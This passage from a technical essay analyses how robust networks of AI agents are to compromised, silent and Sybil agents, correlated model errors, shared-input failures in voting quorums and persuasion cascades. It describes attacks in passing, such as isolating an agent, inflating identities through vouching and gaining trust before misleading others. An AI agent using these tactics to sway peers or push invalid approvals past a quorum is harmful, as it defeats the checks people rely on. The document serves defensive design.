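A network tolerates more compromised agents when they are placed at random, but the tolerable share still shrinks as the network grows. For F = 1, in a network of n agents, an honest agent with two compromised neighbours becomes likely once the number of compromised agents reaches about √(2n) divided by the average number of neighbours. That is about six agents (0.06%) in a network of 10,000, and about 53 (0.005%) in a network of a million with 27 neighbours each.

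### Agents that drop out

The same network can survive far greater losses if agents merely stop responding. After random removals, the remaining agents still form an Erdős–Rényi graph with link probability 0.0022, so the ordinary connectivity threshold applies to them. If m agents remain, each has about 0.0022m neighbours, and the network is at the threshold when this equals ln m, at about 3,700 agents.

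For k = 1, the limit that Zhao uses for k-connectivity gives a probability of roughly exp(−e^(−α)) that no remaining honest agent is isolated, where α = 0.0022m − ln m and m is the number of honest agents left. The chance of at least one isolated honest agent is about 8% when half the agents are compromised, 45% when 60% are, and 98% when 70% are. About 60% of the agents can therefore be compromised before isolated honest agents become likely.

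The network can lose 6,000 agents to silence but is in danger from ten that lie, because an agent is isolated only if all its neighbours go silent, whereas two lying neighbours can mislead it. The figure of 6,000 is relevant when agents can check what they receive, as with computer-checked proofs, because a compromised agent can then do little more than withhold information or waste time. It also assumes that agents are removed at random. An attacker could isolate the least-connected agent by removing only its neighbours, of which there are typically six or seven.

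K-out graphs show a similar contrast. Each agent must pick K = 6 others to guarantee F = 1 in the limit of large n. If we apply the threshold that Sood and colleagues proved for random removals, a K = 6 graph of 10,000 agents could lose about 39% of its agents before disconnection became likely. They also proved that K = 2 is enough to keep a large network connected if the number of random removals grows more slowly than √n.

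### False identities

Any count of compromised agents assumes that each name on the network belongs to a separate agent. In a Sybil attack, one attacker presents many identities. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed how hard this is to prevent without a trusted authority. Two identities can then prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in a short time. Douceur proved four limits on such checks:

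- An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as 50 participants.
- If the checks don't all happen at once, a single attacker can pass any number of them by reusing the same resources.
- If members admit anyone whom q existing members vouch for, q compromised members can admit unlimited false identities.
- If honest members don't coordinate when they run their checks, even an attacker with minimal resources can create one identity for every q of them. With 10,000 honest members and q = 3, that is 3,333 identities.

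The growth rule for k-robust networks has the same weakness as vouching, because it also accepts dishonest newcomers. In a 3-robust network, three compromised members could admit a false newcomer linked to all three, and then keep adding more until false identities outnumbered honest agents. The list of joins would still prove that the network was 3-robust, even as the number of compromised agents grew without limit.

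False identities linked only to one another do no direct harm, because trimmed averaging uses only the values of an agent's neighbours. They become a problem when several of them connect to the same honest agent, which the growth rule does not prevent.

Some defences limit these connections by using a network of real trust. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, assumes that each link represents trust between two people. An attacker can invent identities and links among them, but must win an honest person's trust to link to the honest part of the network. Such a link is called an attack edge.

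The method uses random walks along the links and assumes that the honest part of the network is fast-mixing, meaning that where a short walk ends depends little on where it started. Walks from honest members then spread widely and often meet, while walks from false identities must pass through the few attack edges to reach the honest part. In SybilGuard, an earlier version, walks that cross the same link in the same direction merge and stay merged. Only a limited number of distinct routes can therefore emerge from each attack edge, and each route can register only one identity.

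In simulations with a million honest nodes, SybilGuard accepted about 2,000 false identities per attack edge and SybilLimit about ten. This limits the share of false identities but does not fix F. If an attacker has 1,000 attack edges, SybilLimit might accept 10,000 false identities, or about 1% of the total. If agents then linked at random to an average of 27 accepted identities, about 30,000 honest agents would have at least two false neighbours.

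A compromised agent makes this worse because all its links to honest agents become attack edges. With 22 such links, it could bring in about 220 false identities.

The evidence on fast mixing is also divided. Yu and colleagues tested three real social networks, the largest with nearly a million members, and found that walks of 10 to 20 steps were enough. But *iPersea* (2014) cites measurements by Mohaisen and colleagues showing that many real social networks mix more slowly than these defences assume, and *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) also reports negative results for many networks. On the Chinese social network RenRen, many false accounts had numerous links to honest users and few to one another, so attack edges were not scarce. Networks of AI agents may be even less suitable. The trust network on the Pilot Protocol was split into 104 pieces, and a walk that starts in one piece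 cannot reach another.

The most direct remedy for Sybil attacks is an authority that gives each participant exactly one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate these attacks completely. It is practical for a company that deploys all the agents itself. In an open network, one owner may legitimately run thousands of agents, so the authority would need to record who owns each one. A designer could then limit how many of an honest agent's neighbours belong to any one owner. Certification still doesn't show that an agent is honest or that separately owned agents will fail independently.

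### Failures with a shared cause

Agents built on the same model may all give in to the same attack or make the same mistake. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that vote on whether to change a computer system. All of them follow the voting procedure, yet enough approve a dangerous change for it to go ahead. Suppose that on 1% of requests, a shared flaw makes every copy of a model approve the same invalid action, and the copies have enough votes to pass it. He and Yu prove that the chance of a bad approval is then at least 1%, however many more copies join.

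Their voting rules count these errors separately from attacks. Suppose there are N agents, of which at most f are Byzantine. At most e honest agents wrongly approve the same invalid action, and at most u fail to give a usable approval to a valid one. If an action needs q approvals, three conditions are sufficient:

- q > f + e, so that an invalid action can't pass;
- 2q − N > f, so that two conflicting actions can't both pass;
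- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a valid action can pass.

With f = 1 and no honest errors, four agents and three approvals are enough. With e = 3 and u = 1 as well, the group needs seven agents and five approvals. But if all the honest agents share a flaw that can affect them all at once, then e is N − f and q would have to exceed N, so no number of agents satisfies the conditions.

Different models' errors overlap heavily, which limits the benefit of using several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a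 question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Nine models may therefore count as far fewer than nine independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k models with average correlation φ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k−1)φ) independent votes, which is about 2.2 here. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1/φ, or about 2.6.

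All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer. No network or trimming rule can help in such cases, because every agent already has the same wrong answer.

Pairwise correlations can understate this risk. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and no two of them have correlated errors. These pairwise figures are consistent with all three being wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

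Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether combining model families reduces shared errors. They used simple classifiers to read judgements about factual claims from the internal activity of 15 models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

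This is because individual error rates matter too. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

If two agents each err 20% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both err from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces it to 4.2%. A varied group may therefore be worse than a uniform one if the variety comes from weaker models. Under He and Yu's rules, a mixed group gets credit only if tests show that fewer of its members approve the same invalid action.

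Even models with unrelated flaws can fail together if they all rely on one source of information. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) count how many separate faults would be needed to reach enough agents to approve an action. If an action needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three reviewers read the same outdated monitoring feed, one fault is enough. Adding reviewers doesn't help if three approvals still suffice, because the same three can approve the action. A designer could require more approvals or give reviewers separate evidence, such as network traffic, signals from running services and transaction logs. He and Yu checked the mechanism in simulations and published 120 tasks for testing it on real models.

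A leaked credential can have a similar effect if many agents share it. In the earlier example, a million agents hold an average of 0.25 credentials each from a pool of 1,000, so each credential has about 250 holders. If a credential is the only proof of identity, an attacker who obtains it can pose as any holder to all the others. Each holder then can't trust messages from about 249 other agents, even though all of them may be honest.

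Requiring two shared credentials for each link reduces this risk. Suppose each agent holds 88 keys from a pool of 50,000, as in one of Zhao's examples. An attacker who captures ten agents learns about 1.7% of the keys, which exposes about 1.7% of links that depend on one key and about 0.03% of links that depend on two. Giving each agent its own credential removes the problem, unless the attacker compromises the issuer.

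### Influence that spreads during discussion

F can also rise after the agents start exchanging messages. An honest language model that accepts a false or harmful message may repeat it and become another bad source for its neighbours. Abedini and colleagues call this a persuasion cascade.

They identify three protections: adding harmless agents, making agents harder to persuade, and reducing trust in suspected attackers. More agents cost more to run, and stubborn agents find it harder to agree, so they propose adjusting trust during the discussion. This defence worked in their experiments, although an attacker could try to behave well until the others trusted it.

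Isolation is a simpler protection. In the voting system that He and Yu propose, each agent receives its own package of evidence and judges it separately. This prevents agents from persuading one another, but also from correcting one another's mistakes. A designer can combine the two approaches by having agents form their answers in isolation before ordinary code exchanges and averages them. Persuasive arguments then can't spread, although false values still can if some agent has more than F compromised neighbours.

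### Ordinary mistakes and the cost of a larger F

Agents also make mistakes without any attack. If each of 10,000 agents gets a question wrong 5% of the time, about 500 will be wrong on a typical question. With a million agents, the number is about 50,000.

A designer can count mistaken agents as honest, which keeps F small but weakens the guarantee, because the honest range then includes their wrong values. Counting them as compromised instead keeps the result within the range of the correct agents' values, but F must be large enough to include the mistaken agents. Lee and colleagues take this second approach, but regard mistaken agents as only temporarily Byzantine, because discussion may correct them.

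The total number of mistakes grows in proportion to n, but F-local guarantees depend on how many fall among one agent's neighbours. If mistakes are independent, that number grows much more slowly. The table shows what an Erdős–Rényi network of 10,000 agents needs for the usual (2F+1)-robustness guarantee to hold at least 99% of the time:

| Compromised or mistaken agents | F needed | Average neighbours |
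|---|---|---|
| 1, anywhere | 1 | 22 |
| 100, at random | 6 | 41 |
| 500, at random | 18 | 85 |
| 100, chosen by an attacker | 100 | More than 400 |

Setting F high therefore requires a manageable number of messages if mistakes are scattered, but far more if an attacker chooses the targets. If each agent sends one message to each neighbour, the last network needs more than four million messages per round. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million during their entire work on the Navier–Stokes problem. A high F can also make agents discard useful values from honest agents, although extra trimming improved agreement in one of Anand and Pappas's tests.

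These figures are conservative for ordinary mistakes, because the guarantee assumes all F agents behave in the most harmful way possible. Mistaken agents don't try to block agreement, and errors in opposite directions may partly cancel out.

But more links can't make up for a high error rate. In a large Erdős–Rényi network, this guarantee can cover an F of at most about a quarter of the average number of neighbours. If more than a quarter of all agents are wrong, a typical agent has more wrong neighbours than the guarantee can cover. The nine models in Kohli's main test were each wrong on 28% to 36% of the items, which were chosen to include many that people disagree about. At those rates, the guarantee would fail even if the models' errors were independent.
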